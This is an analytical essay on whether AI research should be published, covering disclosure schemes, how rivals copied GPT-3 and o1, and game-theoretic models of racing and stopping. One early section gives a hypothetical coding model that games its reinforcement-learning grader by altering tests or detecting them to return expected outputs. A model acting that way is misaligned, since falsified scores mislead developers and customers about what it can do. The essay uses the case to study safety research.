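Lambert distinguishes between kinds of openness that serve different people. People watching for dangerous progress need to know what unreleased models can do. People trying to understand why a model behaves as it does may learn more from documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave. Others may need the reward model, which scores answers during training, to see whose preferences it reflects.

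Although he advocates very open research, he also accepts that companies will not publish everything. For new algorithmic tricks, or for weights from before safety training, he suggests structured access, in which screened researchers use a model in a secure setting and work independently of the company. He adds that most of the harm he has seen from transparency has to do with competition between companies. Someone who wants to slow the race would reply that this competition is what worries them.

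### Research that improves both capability and safety

Anyone restricting capability research also has to define it, and much alignment work would fit the definition. In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further on people's judgements of its answers so that the model would do what users intended. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes the paper in a sample of eight influential alignment papers. But the training also made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT. Navaie's sample also includes the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, as an example of safety testing.

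A hypothetical case shows how hard it would be to separate the two. A company trains a coding model by reinforcement learning. An automatic grader runs tests on the model's code and scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader passes the model's answers on 800 of 1,000 tasks, but engineers who read those answers find that only 500 solve the problem. In the other 300, the model has altered the tests or written code that recognises them and returns the expected output.

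The engineers move the tests to where the model cannot reach them and train it again with the same computing power. The grader now passes 700 answers, of which 680 are genuine. The official score has fallen from 80% to 70%, but the share of tasks the model actually solves has risen from 50% to 68%.

Suppose engineers discover that a model is cheating the training process meant to shape its behaviour, and they fix the problem. They have learned something about safety, but they have also done capability research, because the same computing power now produces a model that is better at programming. If they write a paper about this work, a censor would have to remove whatever would help rivals.

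If the censor cuts the repair from the paper, other developers will keep training models that cheat. If the censor leaves the repair in but cuts the scores and training settings, outsiders can't check that it worked, while rivals still get the useful idea, which fits in a sentence. Leaving only the number of cheated answers would warn the public, but a competent rival would guess that a better grader was worth building. If the censor blocked the whole paper, the company could keep advertising the old model's 80%, and customers would have no reason to doubt it.

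Publishing the grader could also make it less useful. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that people tend to game a measure once they know it decides something important. Yet outsiders who don't know what a system's developers trained it to maximise won't fully understand it. Hall and colleagues draw lessons about openness from computer security, but they know of no good parallel to this problem there.

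Security researchers have spent decades arguing against "security by obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the design. Hall and colleagues admit that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they argue that people who depend on secrecy feel safer than they are and miss faults that outsiders would have found.

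Anonymous data is one example. Companies and public bodies used to release personal records, believing that people could not be identified from them. Critics had doubts early on, but practice changed only after researchers showed they could identify people in data such as Netflix viewing histories. Publishing these attacks made organisations more careful and encouraged mathematicians to define privacy more precisely. But organisations could not recall the data they had already released.

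Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish it. This is a good model for reporting failures in AI systems, but it works less well for training methods, because a company can repair a software flaw after it is published but can't make rivals forget a better way to train models. In the coding example, the repair is itself the capability gain, so waiting until a repair exists would not make the paper less useful to rivals.

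Hall and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Outside scrutiny helps only if people look for faults and developers fix them promptly. Security also has no equivalent to the fear that widely available AI could threaten human survival. Their paper gives good reasons to let outsiders examine AI systems, but it does not show that companies should publish every advance.

### Publishing evidence without the recipe

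Navaie proposes a way to open up safety research without requiring companies to publish everything behind it. Researchers would choose among four levels of disclosure:

- publish the code, the test procedure and, where the law allows, the data
- publish with sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks removed
- give the sensitive material only to vetted outsiders who can check the work
- announce now what they are withholding and why, and release it when the risk has fallen

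Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial plans and data on side effects but not the manufacturing process. To stop companies from using danger as an excuse, a committee would review each decision to withhold material. Its members would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, although a company's own safety team could sometimes take the expert's place. They would record who might misuse the material, how much harm could follow and when to reconsider, and they would sign a public notice. Other people could appeal the decision.

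Under such a system, the company with the cheating model could publish the number of false passes, how its engineers found them and how many remained. Vetted researchers could run the model and the grader, while the training settings stayed private. Outsiders could then check the company's safety claim without giving competitors its full training method. But those competitors are the developers who most need the repair, and the company would be unlikely to choose them as vetted researchers, so it would still need to share some safety methods as well as the evidence.

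The scheme is still untested. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, but the sample was small and only one person assessed it. Navaie also acknowledges that a company adopting the rules alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided, and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators could make the rules mandatory.

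Someone could therefore support publishing results but want methods kept secret. Governments and the public need to know what a system can do and how it fails, but they rarely need to know how to train it. A person who takes this position could accept that results will encourage some rivals and still think the warning they provide is worth it. Lambert's view is harder to reconcile with this compromise, because he wants more people to know how to build the models.

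Anthropic has recently made both choices with discoveries in cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described two new attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems then in use.

In December Anthropic was far more guarded. It announced in a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. These methods were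 for breaking codes rather than training models, but the companies faced the same choice between only warning of a danger and also publishing the method.

People who run computer systems can act on the warning without the attack itself, by moving to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. The US government called for a faster move, and both companies brought forward their own moves. In this case, at least, people had a plan for responding to a dangerous ability. But the government learned of the weaknesses privately, so its response did not depend on publication. The public announcement mattered more for everyone else who has to change their systems.

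Attackers also learned from it that there was something to find, much as OpenAI had from September's rumour. Because the methods are secret, most outsiders have to take the companies' and the government's word for how serious the weaknesses are.

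## How much competitors gain from published research

Supporters of restriction assume that AI companies would advance noticeably more slowly without one another's publications. Nobody has tested this directly. But since 2020, developers have disclosed very different amounts about their models, and rivals have taken different lengths of time to match them. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much publication helps competitors.

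### Copies of GPT-3

The most detailed historical evidence comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out in 2022 as a research fellow at Rethink Priorities. Cottier examined nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model and two were clearly weaker. He recorded when each developer finished its model, what the computing cost, how big the team was and what it published. He relied mainly on public sources but also questioned about 30 people, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

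OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it didn't announce it until December 2021, so someone going by announcements alone would have thought OpenAI's lead had lasted about a year longer than it did. Nobody deliberately copied GPT-3 and shared the result until 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B.

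Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as what most helped other developers, ahead of donated computing power and free software for large training runs. The biggest obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train such large models. Methods and data held developers back much less, since most methods were public and the data was cheap by comparison.

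The strongest rivals learned something different from GPT-3 than the weaker ones did. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but Cottier thinks they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. Once they knew, they built their own, and he doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them. This fits the argument that news of a success draws rivals in, though both companies were already large AI developers.

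Smaller developers needed the details more than large ones did. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, tried to copy GPT-3 but produced a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed the group by two months and Meta by only two weeks. EleutherAI also took its training settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for good ones, which he thinks saved it a month (two weeks in another of his estimates).

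He estimates that publishing all the settings generally saves a copier about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. Meta's whole project used about $6 million of computing by his estimate, so an 8% saving would be $480,000, which a company able to pay for the rest could probably also pay.

The effect of a publication ban depends most on how long others would take to make the same discoveries on their own. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. A ban would have been almost pointless if the true figure was one month, but would have caused a substantial delay if it was 18.

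He also tried to work out how surprising GPT-3 was, using three estimates of when people should have expected a model trained with that much computing power. The average trend pointed to June 2022, allowing for unusually large models gave July 2020, and an offhand comment from one researcher suggested May 2021. He weighted these 30%, 50% and 20%, and concluded that GPT-3 had come 11 months early. Different weights would have changed the answer by many months.

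Many of Cottier's figures are his own estimates. He warns that some ranges span a factor of ten, that all his cases come from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence. The dates and order of events are more reliable than the estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

He also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. He believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not calculate by how much. If his six-month figure is right, an embargo on GPT-3 would have stopped delaying the closest rival after about that long, though it might still have delayed weaker developers.

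### Whether the paper or the product got the attention

If publicity was the largest factor, it matters which of OpenAI's releases produced it. The writer Gwern, who followed this research closely, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the GPT-3 paper had come out to "remarkably little interest from researchers". OpenAI had not written a blog post about it or sought press coverage. The public took some notice only after OpenAI let a limited number of people try the model.

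Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people had scoffed at the paper because such a large model seemed to have made only modest gains in test scores. In the months after the paper came out, examples of the model's writing changed their minds. Cottier also noticed that the big rise in excitement came when people posted their results online.

This suggests that deployment caused much of the effect that people credit to publication. But Google and DeepMind employed specialists who did not need a viral example to understand a paper. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper, so the date of Gopher does not show whether the paper or the access mattered more to DeepMind. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 told Cottier that the team began building larger language models soon after he arrived, for its own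 reasons. He said GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement.

The paper also showed that OpenAI had got GPT-3 to write well mostly by making an existing design much larger. Users could not have learned this from the product, and it was the useful part of the paper for a company with plenty of chips.

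Gwern's wrong predictions are a reason for caution about predicting how competitors will respond. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but by 2022 several had built their own versions of GPT-3. Gwern then expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay, because the launch of ChatGPT had panicked them into doing so. That launch was also a deployment, so a ban on papers would not have prevented it.

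### When the leader keeps its method secret

In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published their architecture and training settings, so the cases can't show what happens when a leading company withholds its method. OpenAI's o1 is a better test of that.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training recipe. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

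DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper describing its training. In the paper's simplest experiment, DeepSeek gave its V3 model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

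The two releases were 130 days apart. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reaches the same figure by comparing their scores. Withholding the method therefore gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over its fastest open competitor, counting from o1's public release. OpenAI had been working on the idea before then, so its real lead was longer.

It is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained from OpenAI's announcement of o1. The announcement named reinforcement learning and showed that it was worth paying for, which is valuable to know even without the technical details. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use for R1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar reasoning model in the same week as R1. This timing suggests that any capable team could have developed the method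 once it knew which approach to try.

Publishing the R1 recipe helped a different group, researchers with few resources. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used about $30 of computing to get a small model to develop similar reasoning on a number game. They had not copied R1, but they had learned how the training worked, which no one with so few resources had been able to do from OpenAI's announcement.

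Open-weight models still typically lag closed ones by a few months. Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

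Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI estimates an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months on computer security tasks. A comparison of 17 tests earlier in the year found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may be training on material similar to the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

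OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and settings, but no open model equalled it for almost two years. Open developers now take two to ten months to match models whose methods are largely secret. This suggests that published methods are not the main factor in how quickly they catch up. It does not show that secrecy is harmless to them, because they have far more money and experience than their predecessors did in 2020 and can train on closed models' answers.

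Closed companies also keep up with one another. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159 on its index of ability, while the best open model scored about 152. Each score is uncertain by several points. None of the four companies had a clear lead, although all were keeping most of their methods private. These figures cover only released models, and a company might be much further ahead with an unreleased one.

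Published methods probably matter more among the companies that are catching up. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of its 2025 model Kimi K2 closely on the one DeepSeek had described for V3. A restriction on American companies alone would not affect this sharing between Chinese developers. One that also covered Chinese developers could slow it, which might widen the gap between open and closed models.

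### What it costs to rediscover a method

If a ban kept a method unpublished, rivals would have to find it themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates how much computing power this would take. From the reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier versions of each, he listed 36 advances in methods that the developers had used in the main stage of training. He then added up the computing power used in the experiments in the papers that introduced those advances.

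About half of the advances needed no more than eight H100 chips, or no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Google's researchers developed the transformer with about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine. A quarter of the advances used almost no computing in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some needed many chips at once for a short test.

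On these figures, a frontier company would easily have enough computing power to repeat most of the experiments. But Barnett counts only experiments that appeared in the final papers. He leaves out failed attempts, which may have used much more computing, and a rival that did not know the answer would have failures of its own. Among advances that used a significant amount of computing, the total used also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

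Barnett's list also shows how much a good developer borrows. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 advances that he found in DeepSeek-V3. The other 12, or about 70%, came from elsewhere, and the real share may be higher because companies tend to cite their own work. This supports the case for restriction, since one company seems unlikely to have found all 12 as quickly by itself. However, the list includes only published methods, which will stay public, so a new ban would affect only later research.

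Some advances matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much more computing the versions without them needed to do equally well. Most individual improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so one set of improvements cut computing by a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 expected if their effects had multiplied.

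Two changes behaved differently, because they saved more as the amount of computing grew. One was the move to the transformer from an older architecture called the LSTM. The other was the better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind published in the Chinchilla paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, better methods had reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the new balance for 3.7. Because these factors multiply, their share of the progress is

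ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The estimate is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than those it describes, so the exact share is uncertain. The general pattern has a clear consequence for a ban. Keeping dozens of minor improvements secret might do very little, while keeping the transformer secret could have changed the whole field. Publication of an advance like that also helps the richest rivals most, since they have enough computing power to get the full benefit.

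Such advances are also harder to rediscover, because a small experiment may not show their value. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, for example, researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide computing power between model size and training text, and they recommended models that were too large for the amount of text. The mistake wasted little computing power at the sizes they had tested but much more in larger runs. Companies that followed the published advice would have wasted computing power until DeepMind corrected it, though Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many companies followed it.

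*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) combines the two findings. Testing a new idea often takes little hardware (which would also make a ban on research hard to police), but confirming that it works at full scale takes a great deal. People in the industry report that many ideas do well in small trials and then fail in large ones. A frontier company that reports an idea has worked at full scale therefore spares its rivals the most expensive test.

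### Ways around a publication ban

Rivals have other ways to learn. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists several ways for outsiders to get the equivalent of a model that its developer has withheld. They can develop it independently, steal it, wait for a leak, distil it, buy access through a middleman, or use a competitor's release. His model is about access to finished models, but the arithmetic also works for methods. If each route delivers the method at a steady rate, and the routes are independent, the rates add up. The average wait is

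1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λₙ)

where each λ is the rate for one route.

Suppose a rival would learn a method from publications at a rate of 2 a year, which would mean an average wait of six months if there were no other route. Independent discovery adds 1, hiring new staff adds 0.5, and all other routes add 0.5. The total is 4 a year, so the rival waits three months on average. A ban on publication removes the fastest route, which reduces the total to 2 and lengthens the average wait to six months. These rates are invented, and the real delay would probably be shorter than this calculation suggests, because a rival that could no longer read the paper would try harder to hire someone who had worked on it.

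Of the ways research reaches competitors, staff moves are probably the hardest to stop. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper and Jared Kaplan on the scaling paper, and both co-founded Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI had published neither paper, Anthropic would still have started with people who knew what was in them. Departing employees also remember which experiments failed, even if trade-secret law can stop them from taking files.

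Stolen files give a competitor details that people forget. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. Cottier left theft and leaks out of his study because he saw no sign that they had mattered for models like GPT-3. Theft and leaks may matter more now that the leading companies publish less and their secrets are worth more.

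A ban on publishing papers would not affect distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a deployed one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by keeping their best model private and selling a smaller one trained on its answers.

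Competitors learn less from ordinary use of a product. Users of o1 could see that it took longer over hard questions and did better on them, so competitors knew roughly what to aim for. Competitors can also discover a method independently, as Moonshot did with its reasoning model, although an announcement from the leader can help researchers decide which of their ideas to try first.

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. A large company can hire a rival's engineers or pay for millions of answers from its model to train on. Most university groups can do neither, so a publication ban would delay them longest. These groups include many of the researchers who study how AI systems fail.

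### An example with five companies

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the other routes matter. Suppose five companies each find 10 useful results a year. Each also learns 60% of the 40 results that the other four find, by whatever route. That gives each company 10 + 24 = 34 results. A ban on publication lowers the share that it learns from the others:

| Share learned from others | Own results | Learned from others | Total | Change |
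|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no ban) | 10 | 24 | 34 | |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12% fewer |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 18 | 47% fewer |

The effect of restricting publication depends on how far it reduces the share of research benefits that goes to competitors. For the leading American companies, this share seems more likely to fall only a little, because they already publish few of their best methods and have still stayed close to one another. Companies that build on published work, as Moonshot did, could lose much more.

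The example assumes that no two companies find the same thing. Suppose instead that some findings overlap, so each company can learn only 20 results from the others. It would have 22 results without a ban, 20 (9% fewer) if the share fell to 50%, and 14 (36% fewer) if it fell to 20%.

It also treats a result as either learned or lost, but a ban might only delay it. If each company learned the same 24 results six months later than before, it would get 12 of them in the first year, for a total of 22 including its own. From the second year it would be back to 34 a year, although it would always be six months behind on the others' work. Such a ban would delay progress once but would not lower its rate after the first year.

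Companies also improve their models by using more computing power, which a publication ban would not restrict. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. The older estimate is that better methods contribute a further factor of three a year. On these estimates, a developer would improve by a factor of 100 in about 22 months without a ban. If progress from methods falls in proportion to the number of results, the same improvement would take about 23 months with 12% fewer results and about 28 months with 47% fewer, so even the severe case would slow overall progress by only about a fifth.

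The most doubtful assumption is that all results are worth the same. If a few large advances account for most progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found, losing 12% of results could mean losing almost nothing or losing an advance as important as the transformer. The example also assumes that each company's own output stays at 10, but researchers who saw less of other people's work might find less themselves, and some might leave for a place where they could publish. Others might find more, because their company could no longer rely on rivals' papers.

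### When AI systems do the research

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research. Frontier companies are now trying to hand more of it to AI systems. If they succeed, publication could become either more or less important to their competitors.

Published research would matter less to competitors if AI systems made it easy to rediscover the results. A company with thousands of AI researchers could try most of the plausible ideas itself, as long as it had enough chips for the experiments. How much difference this makes depends on whether research is limited by ideas or by computing power, and Scher notes that it is not publicly known which one limits frontier AI. If computing power is the bottleneck, knowing which large experiment succeeded would still save a rival a lot of money.

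AI systems could make each publication more useful to competitors. A human team may take weeks to read a paper, decide that it matters and rebuild the method. AI agents could try the method in every new paper on the day it appeared, and might need only a hint of how it works to rebuild it.

Automation could also leave one company producing far more than the others. In the example above, suppose the leader's AI systems raise its output from 10 results a year to 40, while the other four companies still find 10 each. When companies learn 60% of one another's results, the leader has 64 a year and each of the others has 52. If a ban cuts that share to 20%, the leader has 48 and each of the others has 24. The leader loses a quarter of its results and the others lose more than half, so its advantage grows from 23% to 100%.

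Competitors would also learn less from hiring if fewer people knew how the best methods work. Theft would become more tempting, because someone who stole the weights of an AI system that does research could run as many copies as they had chips for.

Companies may prefer to keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of frontier companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The researchers were more divided on whether companies would sell models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected companies to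 sell them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

These expectations come from a small group, since most of the 182 invited researchers did not take part. Twelve mentioned protecting a competitive advantage, and ten said that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research than for customers. Another ten said that the need to earn money and satisfy investors would push companies to sell. If companies did sell, competitors could rent the leader's AI researcher and use it to improve their own models. They might gain more from that than from reading the leader's papers, and a ban on publication would not prevent it.

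## Whether companies race harder when they can see each other's progress

A company can show rivals how far it has got without explaining how it got there. Test scores, training measurements and launch dates all reveal its position. Knowing this could make competition worse, because a company that sees a rival close behind may cut back on safety work to stay ahead. But companies that would all like to slow down also need to see whether the others are slowing down.

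Most of the work on this question is mathematical. Researchers have built several models of dangerous races, and their results differ on whether information helps. OpenAI provided a real case in November 2026, when it published measurements that companies normally keep from competitors.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

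- c is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and μ.
- μ sets how much skill matters. The most a team can gain by dropping all precautions is 1, so a large μ means that skill usually decides the race.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
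- n is the number of teams.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

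s = Δ/e

or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

In an example with e set at 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.7, and the other team would cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, because a 30% chance of success is better than losing. If the leader chose 0.4, its score would be 1.0, and the other team could do no better than tie, even with no safety at all. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8 the chance would be 20%, and with a lead of 0.1 it would be 90%. Less enmity also helps. At e = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.4 could choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win.

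Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other situations. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that, which they think was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
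|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With private information, a weak team cuts safety because it assumes it is probably behind, while a strong team can be careful. The winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. With public information, two strong teams will also take large risks if they find they are close. Public information therefore leads to worse results in the first row, where skill matters a lot.

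Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but the third row is an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters less, public information is safer than private information, as they acknowledge later in the paper. The only part of the claim that holds in every case is that total ignorance is safest, and companies that have been training models for years can't return to that.

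With μ and e both at 1 and public information, going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 67% to 83%. This supports part of the case against publishing results, since an announcement that attracts new competitors would make this race more dangerous even if the existing teams learned nothing from it.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their racers are two states, and the first wins with probability

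exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, small differences count for more, and when m is extremely large the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

The change matters most when two states know that they are equal. In the older model, both would abandon safety entirely, because even a tiny advantage wins. In the newer model, the equations give both a safety level of 2/(me), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table shows the results for e = 0.9.

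| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety chosen by equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

At m = 2, a state that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by only five percentage points, and would have a worse technology if it won. So it takes no risks, even though it knows its rival is level with it.

As m falls and luck plays a larger part, the danger falls more slowly under private information than under public information. A state that can't see its rival has to consider every position the rival might be in, and in many of them a small cut in safety would make little difference. It therefore has less to gain from cutting corners to begin with, and changes its behaviour less as m falls. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private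 information when m is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side gains less from being careful, so it is less careful. That raises the risk, but it is the uncertainty about who will win that reverses the effect of information.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is probably high when developers expect fast progress and feel sure of the main technical facts. By that standard it has risen, since OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's training loss from much smaller models. It would rise further if AI systems took over AI research and a small lead grew by itself. But four American companies were almost level in spring 2026, so early leads have mattered little so far. The model's answer for the present race is therefore unclear, and even if it is reassuring now,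 it could change.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles. It then found that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state took risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. Their example of public information is the launch of the Sputnik satellite, which showed the Americans that they had a close rival and made them speed up their programme.

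These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because each was chosen to show one of its outcomes. The missile race also suggests a danger that neither model covers well. Khrushchev gave the Americans false information that they couldn't check. An AI company that exaggerates what an unreleased system can do might have a similar effect, so a rule that lets companies announce results would be safer if outsiders could verify those results.

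Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in a plain-language summary of the work that AI companies have published results for years and still invested in safety, which the older model would not predict. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Two companies deciding when to stop

Both of these models are about how carefully to build something. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model, about when to stop. It starts from an exchange in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh examine what it would take for two companies to stop.

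Their companies advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and neither can start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good, and the more advanced technology determines how large the risk is. Once both have stopped, they can go on selling what they have without further danger. If its rival were standing still, a company would continue as long as

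g > λ

where g is the rate at which more development raises its profits and λ is the rate at which disaster arrives. If another month of work would add 3% to profits and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the company carries on. If the gain has fallen to 1% and the risk has risen to 2%, it would rather stop. But stopping alone does it little good, because its rival would take its customers and keep the danger going.

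When each company sees immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop by the time g has fallen to λ. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two companies. Even with perfect monitoring, the companies go at least as far as one would if its rival had never started. They also count only their own losses, so they may stop far too late for everyone else.

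In practice, companies learn what their rivals are doing only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both companies may race until disaster, since neither can expect the other to respond in time if it stops. With a shorter delay they always stop eventually, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This waiting takes the technology past the point where they would have stopped under perfect monitoring. Under some conditions on profits, shortening the delay proportionally lowers the upper limit on the average overshoot.

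Finally, a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by how strongly a company believes its rival is rational. When trust is low, both companies always race to disaster, but when it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to do so. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and improving monitoring can make the outcome worse at first, before further improvement makes it better.

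A rough example shows why. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will never stop, in which case stopping alone would cost the company 10% of its value. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped therefore saves it 2% on average. But waiting also prolongs the danger in the 80% of cases where the rival has stopped. If the risk of disaster is 1% a month and proof takes six months, the company loses nearly 5% on average by waiting, so it stops at once. If proof takes one month, it loses less than 1%, so it waits. If its rival reasons the same way, neither stops. If proof arrives even faster, stopping early becomes possible again, because a company that stops can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

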